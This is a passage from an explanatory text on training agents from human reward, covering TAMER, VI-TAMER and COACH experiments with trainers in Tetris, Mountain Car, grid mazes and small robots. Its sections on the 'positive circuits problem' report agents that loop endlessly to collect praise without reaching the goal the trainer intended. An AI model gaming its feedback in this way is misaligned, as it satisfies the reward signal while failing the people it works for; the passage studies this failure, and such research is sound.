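Nine people trained the Tetris agent, five of them well versed in artificial intelligence and four with no background in computer science. None knew what features the agent used or how it learned, but the instructions suggested that if the agent wasn't doing what they wanted, trainers could punish more and praise less until the right behaviour appeared, then reward it heavily. After practising, each trainer taught a new agent, which took about 15 minutes. The technically trained participants competed for a prize of Russian vodka or a meal.

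By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for agents that had learned Tetris on their own:

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at its peak | Games to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
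| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER was far ahead at game 3, when the three methods that eventually performed best had not begun to improve. At its peak, the genetic algorithm cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines as TAMER.

The early lead is slightly less remarkable than it looks in the table, because another version of the relational method also learned quickly without a trainer. It cleared about 42 lines in its third game, but its developers rejected it because its performance had collapsed by the fifth game and never recovered.

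TAMER's low peak has several possible causes. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further, so its policy stopped changing. Knox and Stone suspected the learning method instead. Other agents that updated their weights a little at a time had also done badly at Tetris. They also suggested that a weighted sum of those features might rank placements well enough for excellent play but still be too simple to predict how much a person would approve of them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but even a perfect model of approval would have been limited by what the trainers knew about Tetris.

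### Mountain Car

The researchers also tested TAMER on Mountain Car, a faster task. A simulated car starts between two steep hills and must rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to reach the top of the right-hand one. At each step, about every 150 milliseconds, the agent can accelerate left, accelerate right or do neither. The standard task reward is −1 per step, so a higher score means a faster climb. The TAMER agent never received this reward, and the researchers used it only to measure performance.

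Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 episodes, where an episode is one drive to the goal. Knox and Stone treated the first agent as practice and reported results for the other two, which they compared with two Sarsa(λ) agents that learned from the task reward and used the same kind of model. They tuned one Sarsa agent to maximize total reward over its first three episodes and the other to maximize it over 20.

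On average, the TAMER agents did better than the three-episode Sarsa agent throughout. They beat the 20-episode agent for the first five episodes, and after that the two were about equal. Over all 20 episodes, the TAMER agents had a better total than either Sarsa agent. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

Agents taught by the best five trainers consistently outperformed both Sarsa agents, while those taught by the worst five did somewhat worse than the 20-episode Sarsa agent. Knox and Stone picked these groups by their results, so luck probably accounts for part of the gap.

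Episode counts leave out the preparation on both sides. The Sarsa agents' settings came from a search of at least fifty rounds, each with many trial runs. The trainers had a practice agent, and those with technical training were also instructed to drive the car themselves until they had a clear idea of the best strategy. Driving the car first could matter a great deal, because a good move in Mountain Car often looks like a bad one. A trainer who doesn't understand the task might punish the car for reversing away from the goal, and a TAMER agent would treat that feedback as correct.

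Knox and Stone concluded that TAMER reaches a good policy after very few attempts, but that well-tuned agents that learn alone eventually do better. The evidence that these agents do better comes mostly from Tetris, since in Mountain Car the best Sarsa agent matched but did not surpass TAMER within 20 episodes. Knox and Stone proposed relying on the trainer early and on the task reward later, if there is one.

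### Five behaviours for one robot

TAMER should be most useful in tasks that, unlike Tetris and Mountain Car, have no official score, because the trainer can then decide what the agent learns. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) tried this in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* with Nexi, a wheeled robot with a humanlike upper body. Nexi could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. It received only the distance and direction of an object that the trainer moved around the room. The trainer gave feedback by pressing +1 or −1 on a presentation remote.

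To predict approval for an action, the program averaged the labels from the most similar situations in which Nexi had taken that action before. The same program learned five different behaviours, and only the training differed between them:

| Behaviour | What Nexi learned to do | Active training (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Go to | Approach the object and stop in front of it | 27.3 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach and stop about two feet away | 9.5 |
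| Magnetic control | Move as if the object behind it were pushing it away | 7.3 |
| Look away | Turn its back on the object | 5.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Turn from side to side unless the object was close in front | 4.7 |

Knox did all the training himself, so these times are weak evidence of how long a newcomer would need. They also cover only the successful sessions.

Nearly all the failures happened when what the trainer saw didn't match the program's record of events. Nexi took a moment to start moving after choosing a new action, so praise could be credited to the wrong one. The researchers lengthened the actions to 1.5 seconds, or 2.5 for turns, to make them easier to follow. The most common problem was that the object sometimes left the range of the tracking cameras. The program then kept using the object's last known position, while the trainer judged Nexi by where the object really was.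 The researchers added an alarm that sounded whenever this happened, and the next four behaviours succeeded in consecutive sessions. By then Knox also had more practice and a better training strategy, so the improvement can't be attributed to the alarm alone.

### What TAMER asks of the trainer

A TAMER agent considers only the trainer's next press, so the trainer has to take each action's later consequences into account. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) points out that TAMER learns a bad policy if the trainer rewards only results. In the corridor, a trainer who presses +1 only when the agent enters cell 5 teaches it to go right in cell 4. But in cells 1 to 3, every prediction stays at 0, so the agent moves at random however many times it reaches the goal. A Q-learning agent would have learned the route from the same presses.

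Few people in Ho and colleagues' garden experiment saved their praise for when the agent reached the house, which is encouraging for TAMER. But many praised almost any step onto the path, in either direction. A TAMER agent trained this way would have no incentive to walk in circles, because it ignores future reward. But it would predict about the same approval for going forward and going back, so it would have no reason to prefer the direction of the house.

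The trainer must also be able to judge an action soon after it happens. Knox and Stone gave driving and financial investment as examples of fields where learning by making serious mistakes is unacceptable. A passenger can object to a bad turn within a second, but an investor may need years to find out whether a purchase was wise, so pressing a key at the moment of purchase would only record a guess. Knox and Stone left tasks with hidden behaviour or delayed results to future work.

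Even when trainers can judge every action, they have to teach the task piece by piece. Knox and Stone wrote in 2014 that this forces the trainer to "micromanage" the agent. A TAMER trainer can teach a robot to turn left at a certain corner but cannot tell it that its destination is the kitchen. The approval model therefore contains a policy and no separate record of the goal.

Knox and Stone showed the drawback of this by taking agents that had learned to reach the goal reliably and putting an obstacle on the best route through the maze. None of the agents trained with a discount factor of 0 or 0.7 found another route to the goal within 100 steps. Nine of the 19 agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99 did, using a version of TAMER that plans ahead based on predicted approval.

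## What goes wrong when the agent tries to collect as much praise as possible?

An agent with a higher discount factor than TAMER's looks for the behaviour that will earn the most praise over time. It can become very good at collecting praise without doing what its trainer wants. The approach is appealing because the trainer could praise a good result and leave the agent to find a way to it. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues observed in *Social Is Special* (2017) that psychologists have often assumed people respond to praise and punishment in much the same way as such an agent.

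### Pacing up and down the corridor

Suppose the trainer in the corridor gives +1 for every step to the right but punishes only half of the steps to the left, so that a step left earns −0.5 on average. Every press is correct, and the trainer is merely lenient. Once the agent has learned these averages, it can walk to the goal, which ends the run, or it can step right and left between cells 1 and 2 for ever. The returns from cell 1 are

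Walking to the goal: 1 + γ + γ² + γ³

Pacing for ever: 1 − 0.5γ + γ² − 0.5γ³ + … = (1 − 0.5γ) / (1 − γ²)

| Discount factor | Walking to the goal | Pacing for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.99 | 3.9 | 25.4 |
| 1 | 4 | No limit |

With a discount factor of 0.7, going to the goal earns a higher return than pacing, but at 0.99 pacing earns more than six times as much as going to the goal. The best plan at 0.99 is to walk to cell 4, one step from the goal, collecting praise on the way, and then pace there, for a return of about 26.9. In this corridor, the agent begins to turn back once the discount factor passes about 0.82.

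The trainer might try to draw the agent into cell 5 with a bigger reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, that would take 25 presses of the +1 key for the last step alone. With a discount factor of 1, no number of presses would be enough, because the goal gives its reward only once.

A stricter trainer could solve the problem here by giving −1 for every step left. This would cancel the praise for stepping right again, so the agent would gain nothing by pacing. Strictness was not enough in Ho and colleagues' garden, where the agent also earned praise for leaving the flowerbeds.

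In 2012 Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, called this the *positive circuits problem*. Programmers already knew that badly designed bonuses could make an agent go round in loops. Knox and Stone connected the problem to human trainers, who tend to praise more than they punish and so are likely to create such a loop somewhere. At a discount factor of 0.99, a circuit that earns an average of only 0.5 per step is worth about 50, which may well be more than any route to the goal is worth.

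Ho and colleagues calculated that, with a discount factor of 0.99, feedback from 38 of their 39 participants would lead a return-maximising dog back to a square it had already visited. A time limit doesn't remove this incentive. A dog allowed six steps for a four-step route could use the two spare steps to walk back and forth on the path before entering the house.

### Praised for never arriving

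Knox and Stone first tested the idea on feedback they already had. They froze the approval models of the 19 people who had trained the Mountain Car agents and used the models' predictions as the reward for a version of Sarsa(λ). The task was *episodic*, meaning that each episode ended at the goal and the next began with no reward carried over. The program ran 4,000 episodes for each model at each of 15 discount factors, and stopped any episode that had not reached the goal after 400 steps.

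With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible score over the last 500 episodes, and with 0.99, 18 of them did. The agents did learn, since all 19 models predicted more approval per episode at a discount factor of 1 than at 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents that used a discount factor of 1, and each was repeating roughly the same loop of movements.

Many of these cars drove well at first, but their performance collapsed once the agent had learned enough to find the loop. A researcher who stopped the experiment early could have concluded that the method worked.

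But the original trainers had taught agents that responded only to the next press, and they might have given different feedback to an agent that looked further ahead. So Knox and Stone ran a live experiment in their maze. They assigned 42 people to agents with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and stopped each session when the agent reached the goal five times or took 300 steps.

Success fell as the discount factor rose. Each group had only seven to ten trainers, so the small difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily be due to chance. The differences between 0 and 0.9 (p = 0.03) and between 0 and 1 (p = 0.0006) are much harder to explain by chance.

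The agents that never reached the goal had the highest ratios of praise to punishment in their groups. One would normally expect trainers to punish a failing agent more, so their reactions to bad performance can't explain this pattern. The higher the discount factor, the lower the ratio of praise to punishment had to be for an agent to find the goal.

After training, Knox and Stone searched the 42 approval models for positive circuits and found at least one in 35 of them. Even among the trainers who punished more than they praised, half had created one. The seven trainers who had not created any gave over one and a half times as much punishment as praise. Every model in the group with a discount factor of 0 contained a positive circuit, yet that group's agents were the most successful, because they did not look far enough ahead for a circuit to harm them.

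### How earlier systems escaped

When designers program the reward themselves, they rarely choose a discount factor below 0.9. Knox and Stone found that earlier projects with human trainers had discounted the future more heavily, often with factors between 0.7 and 0.9. Sophie's was 0.75, which reduces a reward ten steps ahead to about 6 per cent of its value. Nobody had pointed out or explained the pattern. Perhaps the researchers had kept the settings that worked.

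A 2011 project by Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues seemed to be an exception. They wanted people with artificial limbs to be able to adjust the controls themselves by approving or disapproving of what the limb did. *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* treated key presses as reward with a discount factor of 0.99, and it worked.

The experiment used a simulated arm and muscle signals recorded from one able-bodied volunteer, who reached out, relaxed and pulled back on cue. The learning program had to turn those signals into movements of the wrist and elbow. A trainer saw the target position drawn over the arm's actual position and pressed keys to give a reward of +0.5 or −0.5. The program used an *actor-critic* method, in which the actor chooses the movements and the critic learns to predict the return. The program uses the critic's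 prediction errors to adjust both components. To make the task easier, it learned to control each joint separately before it controlled both.

Training took less than ten minutes of the trainer's time. Afterwards the arm followed the target angles for most of the test, including on signals recorded on a different day. The demonstration used only one person's muscle signals, so it offers little evidence of how well the method would work for other people.

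It also doesn't contradict the positive circuits argument, because the arm's controller discounted future rewards quite steeply in real time. The program acted every 5 milliseconds, so a discount factor of 0.99 reduced a reward one second ahead to about 13 per cent of its value. In the maze, where a step took 800 milliseconds, the same discount factor leaves almost 99 per cent.

The arm task also differed from the maze in that it had no final goal at which the praise would stop. The trainer wanted the arm to keep following the signals, so an agent that tried to collect praise forever was trying to do the task.

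Treating presses as reward still had a drawback. Pilarski and colleagues explained that if a trainer stopped rewarding a behaviour, the critic's errors would grow and the actor would start to explore again. That could help if the user wanted the arm to do something new, but prolonged inconsistent feedback might ruin a good controller.

### Making the goal lead back to the start

Knox and Stone rejected the idea of subtracting enough from every signal to make them all negative. The agent would then lose more the longer it took, so it would try to end the task quickly. They objected that this assumes every ending is a good one. If a pit were closer than the goal, the agent would head for the pit. The designer would have to know in advance which endings the trainer wanted, but the method was meant to let the trainer decide.

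Their own remedy was to make the task *continuing*. The agent treats reaching the goal as a move to the starting square, so it counts the praise it earns on the next run as a consequence of reaching the goal. Only the agent's calculation changes, and the trainer sees the same thing as before.

In the corridor, an agent that enters cell 5 would then go back to cell 1. By always going right, it earns +1 at every step, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Walking to cell 4 and pacing there still earns only about 26.9, so the agent now prefers the goal.

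The change also removes the effect of a trainer's general generosity. Suppose a trainer adds a constant c to every signal. In a task that never ends, this adds

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

to the return of every policy, so the best policy stays the best. In an episodic task, a policy that takes longer to reach the goal collects c more often, and a generous trainer therefore makes delay more attractive.

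The remedy cannot make up for feedback that fails to distinguish the right route from a wrong one. If a trainer in the corridor gave +1 for steps in both directions, as many people in effect did in the garden, pacing would also be worth 100.

### What an agent gains by looking ahead

In 2013 Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, tested the continuing maze with an algorithm they called VI-TAMER. It combines TAMER's approval model, Ĥ, with *value iteration*, a standard planning method that uses the model as its reward function. The agent has a map of the maze, so it knows which square s′ each action a would lead to from square s. For every square, it repeats the update

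V(s) ← the highest value, over all actions a, of Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)

The program did this for all 30 squares every 20 milliseconds, or about 40 times per move. The agent then took the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′). When the discount factor γ is 0, the second term is 0, so VI-TAMER chooses the same action as TAMER.

The maze was small and the planner had plenty of time, so it nearly always found the best plan for the current approval model, or one close to it. Knox and Stone could therefore attribute an agent's poor performance to the learning objective rather than to a slow algorithm. They had used the same planner in the episodic maze for this reason.

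In the continuing version, 107 people trained agents with the same five discount factors. Performance no longer fell as the discount factor rose from 0 to 0.99. The group at 0.99 had the highest proportion of agents that reached the goal five times, although the differences among the four groups below 1 were not significant. Only the agents with a discount factor of 1 seemed to do worse. This is expected, because in an endless task without discounting, every circuit with a net positive reward has an infinite return, so the agent can't use returns to rank them.

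More praise was also no longer a sign of failure. For discount factors up to 0.9, the more successful agents had received more praise relative to punishment, as one would expect. Knox and Stone described the result at 0.99 as the first success in teaching an agent with a long horizon by human reward, excluding cases with very short time steps, such as the prosthetic arm.

Knox and Stone argued that looking ahead helps the agent learn other things, even if a myopic agent learns the maze about as well. They started the agents that had reached the goal five times from each of ten squares off the shortest path, some of which the agents might never have visited. Agents with higher discount factors found the goal more often. With a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached it from all ten squares within 100 steps.

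An agent could produce that result without knowing the goal. With a map and a long horizon, it only has to rejoin the route its trainer praised and follow the old praise to the water. Knox and Stone also noted that agents with different discount factors may have explored these squares by different amounts during training.

Knox and Stone set a harder test by putting an obstacle on the best route, so the agent had to leave the praised path and approach the goal another way. Nine of the 19 agents with a discount factor of 0.99 did so, compared with only one of 14 at 0.9. This is better evidence that long-horizon agents can learn something about where they are supposed to end up, although more than half of them failed.

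### The trouble returns in larger tasks

VI-TAMER can sweep through the maze's 30 squares 40 times between moves, but no computer could sweep through all the states of Tetris. In large tasks, most algorithms concentrate their updates on states near the agent's current position. Knox and Stone called this *local bias*, and they built a second planner to test how it affects an agent that learns from praise. This planner simulated possible 40-step routes from the agent's current square and updated only the squares along them.

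In the continuing maze, with a discount factor of 0.99, agents that planned with full sweeps took a mean of 93 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 272 for agents that used local updates. The medians were 70 and 250, so a few unusually bad sessions do not explain the gap.

Knox and Stone attribute the delay to human feedback being mostly positive. All values start at 0, and praise soon raises those of the squares near the agent, while distant squares stay at 0. The agent therefore keeps returning to the squares it knows, which then get even more updates. The trainer has no chance to praise the last few moves before the goal, because the agent never gets that far.

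Full sweeps avoid this by spreading value to cells the agent has never seen. Suppose that in the continuing corridor only the step from cell 1 to cell 2 has earned +1 so far. With a discount factor of 0.99, full sweeps give cell 1 a value of about 50 and cell 3 a value of about 49, since an agent in cell 3 could soon get back to the praised step. Going on to cell 3 then looks almost as good as turning back. The value of cell 3 stays at 0 if the planner never updates it.

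Faster computers would not have helped much. The agent can take four actions in each square of the maze, so each extra step multiplies the number of routes by four, and a planner four times as fast could search less than one step deeper.

A designer could give unknown squares high starting values so that the agent visits them. But an agent that tried everything would ignore the trainer for long periods, and the trainer might become confused or give up. Knox and Stone suggested starting with an estimate of the trainer's average feedback instead, but they did not test this.

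Making the task continuing had much less effect on agents with local bias. Knox and Stone found no significant difference in success between the continuing and episodic mazes. Among agents that had completed the maze by the shortest route at least once, four of 11 later relapsed into slower routes in the continuing version, compared with seven of nine in the episodic version. This hints at a benefit, but with so few agents the difference could be chance.

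Another experiment by Knox and Stone suggests that a better optimiser can do a worse job when the learning objective is wrong. They added a black pit to the maze, closer to the start than the goal was, and told trainers to keep the robot out of it. Full sweeps in the continuing task again gave the best results. In the episodic task, however, agents with local updates reached the goal ten times more often than agents with full sweeps (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planner was too poor at maximising praise to find the positive circuits.

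### How far ahead should the agent look?

A short horizon protects the agent from positive circuits, but the trainer has to micromanage. A long horizon could spare the trainer much of this work. In principle, the trainer could give +1 only for reaching the goal, and the agent could find the best route itself, even one the trainer had not thought of.

This advantage depends on feedback that people seldom give. In the garden experiment, Ho and colleagues found that only one of 39 people gave feedback that looked like incentives for a return-maximising dog. Trainers may be able to learn this style, but Knox and Stone warned designers not to count on it and recommended choosing a discount factor that suits the feedback people naturally give.

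A moderate horizon might be a reasonable compromise. When Knox and Stone repeated the Mountain Car analysis with a continuing task, performance was best at a discount factor of 0.7, where the car reached the top 8.4 steps sooner than at 0. But that difference was not significant, and performance was still especially poor above 0.9. The learning algorithm also had local bias, so making the task continuing did not make a long horizon safe.

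Knox and Stone advised designers to keep the agent myopic in practical applications, because local bias is probably unavoidable in any task of realistic size. They still expected the greatest future gains to come from long horizons in continuing tasks, if someone could find an algorithm that works with generous trainers when it can't plan for every state.

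## Does feedback depend on how the learner already behaves, and how does COACH use this?

TAMER and VI-TAMER both learn a single number for how much the trainer would approve of each action in each state. Neither accounts for how the agent has been behaving lately. But a trainer might praise a beginner for a clumsy route and scold an expert for the same one. The same action in the same state would have two correct labels, and no single number can fit both. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people give such *policy-dependent feedback* and designed an algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), to learn from it.

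### The same step from three different dogs

People recruited online trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition* (Wang, 2020) describes a grid two squares high and five wide. The dog started in the second square of the bottom row, the yellow square was at the right end of that row, and the two squares between them were green.

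The researchers told each participant that earlier training had made their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them an example. A bad dog walked right, straight through the green squares. A good dog went up, along the top row and down to the goal, which takes five steps. An alright dog also avoided the green squares, but it wasted two steps by first going left.

Each participant then watched three runs and rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50, with "do nothing" at 0. The ratings had no effect on the dog. In the first two runs it behaved as described, but in the third run every dog took the alright route. The opening step of that run was therefore the same step left for everyone, and only the dog's history differed:

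| Dog's behaviour in the first two runs | Mean feedback for the step left | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had watched a bad dog gave significantly more positive feedback than either other group (p < 0.01 for both). The other two groups did not differ significantly from each other.

This is better evidence of policy dependence than the finding that feedback tapers off during training. Fatigue could explain the tapering, but it would not explain why a trainer would scold one dog and praise another for the same step.

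The experiment covered only one step of one small task, and responses within each group varied widely, with standard deviations above 20. The evidence that feedback after bad behaviour was positive, rather than just less negative, is fairly weak, because it narrowly reached significance in a one-sided test (Z = 1.71) and would have missed the usual threshold in a two-sided test. Some participants may also have been responding to the label "bad" or "good" as much as to what they had seen.

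### Does feedback measure improvement?

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that human feedback resembles an action's advantage over what the agent usually does, Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose the dog's first step leads to a return of 1 if it goes right, 2 if it goes left and 3 if it goes up. The step left has an advantage of +1 for a dog that always goes right (V = 1) but −1 for a dog that always goes up (V = 3), even though it leads to the same place.

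The advantage also matches two habits that professional animal trainers learn. They give more praise for a big improvement than for a small one. For the bad dog, going up has an advantage of 2, twice that of going left. Trainers also praise a good action less as the animal adopts it. As the dog learns to go up, V rises towards 3 and the advantage of going up falls towards 0. In the first version of their paper, MacGlashan and colleagues pointed out that this decline in feedback saves the trainer work and removes the need to separate training from use, because a satisfied trainer can stop responding.

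The experiment's results don't fit the advantage perfectly, however. For a dog that always goes left, the step left has an advantage of 0, yet people gave it −18.3, at least as harsh as their response to a dog that had got worse. Perhaps they were annoyed because they had already punished this step twice and the dog had ignored them. Or they may have compared the dog with the best route, and been lenient only with the dog that had been walking through the green squares.

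Research on comparisons suggests that people could plausibly judge behaviour against the best route. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that people's choices between two pieces of behaviour fitted a model based on *regret* better than one based on the reward each piece collected. Regret measures how far the actions fall short of the best policy, whatever the learner usually does. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives an example in which two pieces of behaviour each collect a reward of −2, but one has a regret of 4 and the other, which most people would presumably prefer, has less. The dog's step left has the same regret in all three groups, which fits the groups that saw alright and good dogs but not the group that saw a bad one. People who compare two recordings may use a different standard from people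 who train a live learner.

Ho and colleagues programmed dogs to improve over several days, and trainers still gave them clear praise after a week of perfect behaviour. This is another problem for the idea that feedback tracks advantage, because no action has a positive advantage once a policy is the best possible, so praise should stop. In the shorter version of the experiment, trainers also gave more praise for steps nearer the goal, although each of those steps would have had an advantage of 0 for a dog that had mastered the route.

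More recent evidence is suggestive but less controlled. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, analysed ratings from 50 people who had watched agents learn three computer games. In plots that grouped similar-looking behaviour, the same person's ratings within a group varied widely, although less clearly in the bowling game. Ji and Chen attribute this to shifting expectations, since people may reward exploration early and want results later. But the plots don't show when people gave each rating, so careless or distracted raters could have produced the same pattern.

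In 2026, Bahrpeyma still cited the 2017 experiment as the evidence for policy dependence. That experiment is good evidence that a learner's history can change whether it gets positive or negative feedback, but the evidence that human feedback equals the advantage is much weaker.

### From the policy gradient to a key press

COACH changes the policy directly, without first learning to predict approval or return. In the corridor, the agent can store two numbers for each cell, θ_left and θ_right, which express how strongly it favours each direction. It turns them into probabilities with the *softmax* formula:

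π(right) = e^θ_right / (e^θ_left + e^θ_right)

If the two numbers are equal, the agent tosses a coin. As θ_right grows relative to θ_left, the probability of going right approaches 1.

*Policy gradient* methods adjust these numbers in the direction that raises the expected return, ρ, most steeply. MacGlashan and colleagues started from a theorem by Richard Sutton and colleagues, which gives that direction as

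∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

The symbol ∇ stands for the slopes with respect to all the θ values. The weight d(s) measures how often the agent visits state s, with later visits counting less. The formula raises the probability of actions with high Q at the expense of those with low Q, and gives more weight to states the agent visits often.

The agent can't calculate this sum because it doesn't know Q. COACH instead makes a small update after each step, using the trainer's feedback f:

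Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for the fact that the agent takes some actions more often than others. The agent takes action a with probability π(s, a), so the average update in state s is

Σₐ π(s, a) × f(s, a) ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a) = Σₐ ∇π(s, a) f(s, a)

If the feedback equals Q, the average update is the inner sum of the theorem. If the feedback equals the advantage, the average update contains an extra term, −V(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a). This term is 0 because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. Both kinds of feedback therefore give the same average update.

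The same cancellation applies to any amount the trainer adds to the feedback for every action in a state. This is useful because most people favour praise, and being equally generous to all actions does not change the average update.

An ordinary actor-critic method uses the critic's prediction errors as estimates of the advantage. COACH has no critic, because the trainer provides those estimates.

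### One update in the corridor

Suppose the agent tosses a coin in every cell, with a discount factor of 0.9. In cell 2, Q is about 0.42 for going right and 0.25 for going left, and the advantages are about +0.09 and −0.09. The slope of π(right) with respect to θ_right is π(right) × π(left), or 0.25, and the slope of π(left) is −0.25. The average push on θ_right, before multiplying by the step size, is

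With feedback equal to Q: 0.25 × 0.42 − 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.04

With feedback equal to the advantage: 0.25 × 0.09 + 0.25 × 0.09 ≈ 0.04

Feedback equal to Q and feedback equal to the advantage produce the same average update, but the individual updates are very different. If feedback equals Q, a step left earns +0.25, which makes the agent more likely to go left again. The agent learns to go right only because steps to the right earn more. If feedback equals the advantage, every update pushes the policy in the correct direction.

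A real trainer presses +1 or −1 rather than 0.09. Suppose the agent goes right, the trainer presses +1, and the step size is 0.2. The slopes divided by π(right) are 0.5 and −0.5, so θ_right rises from 0 to 0.1 and θ_left falls to −0.1. The probability of going right is now about 0.55. A −1 after a step left would have the same effect, and if the trainer presses nothing, the parameters don't change. TAMER would go right every time after the same press, so COACH changes behaviour more gradually.

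### Real-time COACH

The basic update assumes that the trainer responds to each action before the next one. MacGlashan and colleagues wanted to train a robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so they developed a version called Real-time COACH.

It deals with reaction time by applying each press to what the robot was doing a fixed number of steps, d, earlier. They set d to 6, which is about 0.2 seconds. That is at the short end of the 0.2 to 0.8 seconds that people usually take, but the algorithm also spreads feedback over older steps with an *eligibility trace*. The trace, e, is a running total of the slopes from recent steps, and it fades by a factor λ at each new step:

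e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α f e

Here s and a are the state and action from d steps ago. With λ = 0, a press affects only that step. With λ = 0.95, the step before it also gets 95 per cent as much credit, and the one before that gets about 90 per cent. On the robot, credit would halve in a little under half a second.

A trainer may want to praise a single movement or a whole performance, so Real-time COACH keeps several traces, and the trainer chooses one with each button press. The robot's controller had +1 and −1 buttons, which used λ = 0.95, and a +4 button, which used λ = 0.9999. With λ = 0.9999, a step from two minutes ago still gets about 70 per cent as much credit as the latest one, so +4 in effect rewarded everything the robot had done in a short session.

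Long traces can cause trouble when a trainer gives feedback often. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent in cell 2 steps left, then right, then right again. The trainer correctly presses −1, +1 and +1. But the later praise also reaches the first step, giving it a total credit of −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = +0.71, so the algorithm reinforces a step the trainer punished. Wang reports that some trainers in a pilot study pressed so often that learning could become unstable, which is one reason to offer a short trace for frequent feedback and a long one for occasional feedback.

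When feedback equals the true advantage, feedback on later steps adds noise to the credit for earlier steps but doesn't bias it, because the advantages of an agent's later steps average 0. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) uses this fact. A trainer who presses +1 for every correct step gives later steps positive feedback on average, which biases the credit for earlier steps.

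The trace also affects how far ahead the agent looks. Each action gets credit for later feedback, multiplied by λ for each step of delay, so λ acts like a discount factor on feedback. With a long trace, a COACH agent can end up repeating the same positive circuits as any other agent that accumulates praise.

### Comparing Q-learning, TAMER and COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues compared the three algorithms with simulated trainers in a larger version of the dog task. The grid was eight squares wide and five high. The start and the goal were at opposite ends of the bottom row, and the six squares between them were to be avoided. The simulated trainers gave three types of feedback:

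- *Task feedback* was +5 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering a square to be avoided and 0 otherwise.
- *Action feedback* also gave +1 for each action that matched a best policy.
- *Improvement feedback* was the advantage of each action under the learner's current policy.

They ran each combination 99 times and compared the median number of steps to the goal, stopping any episode after 1,000 steps.

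| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Learned fastest | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
| Action | Failed by looping | Slightly the best | Good |
| Improvement | Struggled; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | 29% of runs never improved | Best |

Without an eligibility trace, COACH did badly on task feedback because the reward for reaching the goal affected only the last step. A trace of 0.9 carried the reward back to earlier steps, but COACH still learned more slowly than Q-learning.

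Q-learning failed on action feedback because of positive circuits, which are loops that earn the learner net positive feedback each time it repeats them. With a discount factor of 0.99, alternating indefinitely between right and wrong steps was worth about 50, while the best route was worth at most 14.

On improvement feedback, TAMER did very badly for about ten episodes. Its median run then nearly caught up with COACH, but 29 per cent of runs reached the time limit in all 100 episodes. The simulated trainer gave this feedback on only half of the steps, to imitate a person who doesn't respond to everything. When Wang varied that proportion, TAMER failed to converge if it was below 60 per cent, while COACH performed about equally well from 30 per cent upwards. Q-learning performed well with sparse feedback and got worse as feedback became more frequent.

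These results show how much an algorithm depends on the kind of feedback it was designed for. They are less useful for ranking the algorithms, because the improvement feedback came from a program that could read the learner's policy and calculate each advantage exactly, which no human trainer can do.

The TAMER agent was also simplified. It added a fraction of the feedback to its prediction each time instead of correcting its prediction error, so the "prediction" was a running total that could grow without limit. Some of the 29 per cent may be due to this simplification. Shah and colleagues later ran a version with the error correction in a ten-by-ten grid, with only ten runs per agent, and TAMER also had difficulty with advantage feedback there. Q-learning appeared to learn from advantage feedback in that grid, so its failure in the earlier comparison may not be general.

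### Training a robot in two minutes

MacGlashan and colleagues then used Real-time COACH to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It could move forwards or backwards, turn either way, or stay still. The learning program received a simplified version of the camera image, which showed roughly where a pink ball and an orange-topped cylinder were, and how near. The trainer couldn't see this information. The researchers designed these image features by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to deep neural networks.

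The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes, including the time the trainer spent checking that it worked. Three were fairly direct: following the ball, hiding from it, and approaching it when it was far away but backing off when it was near.

The trainer taught the other two in stages. To make the robot alternate between the ball and the cylinder, the trainer first taught it to approach the ball and turn away once it was close, then taught it to do the same with the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot went back and forth between them. To teach the robot to go to the cylinder, the trainer used a method from animal training called *luring*. The robot first learned to follow the ball. The trainer then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed +4 when it arrived. The long trace applied the praise to the whole approach, and afterwards the robot went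 to the cylinder without the ball.

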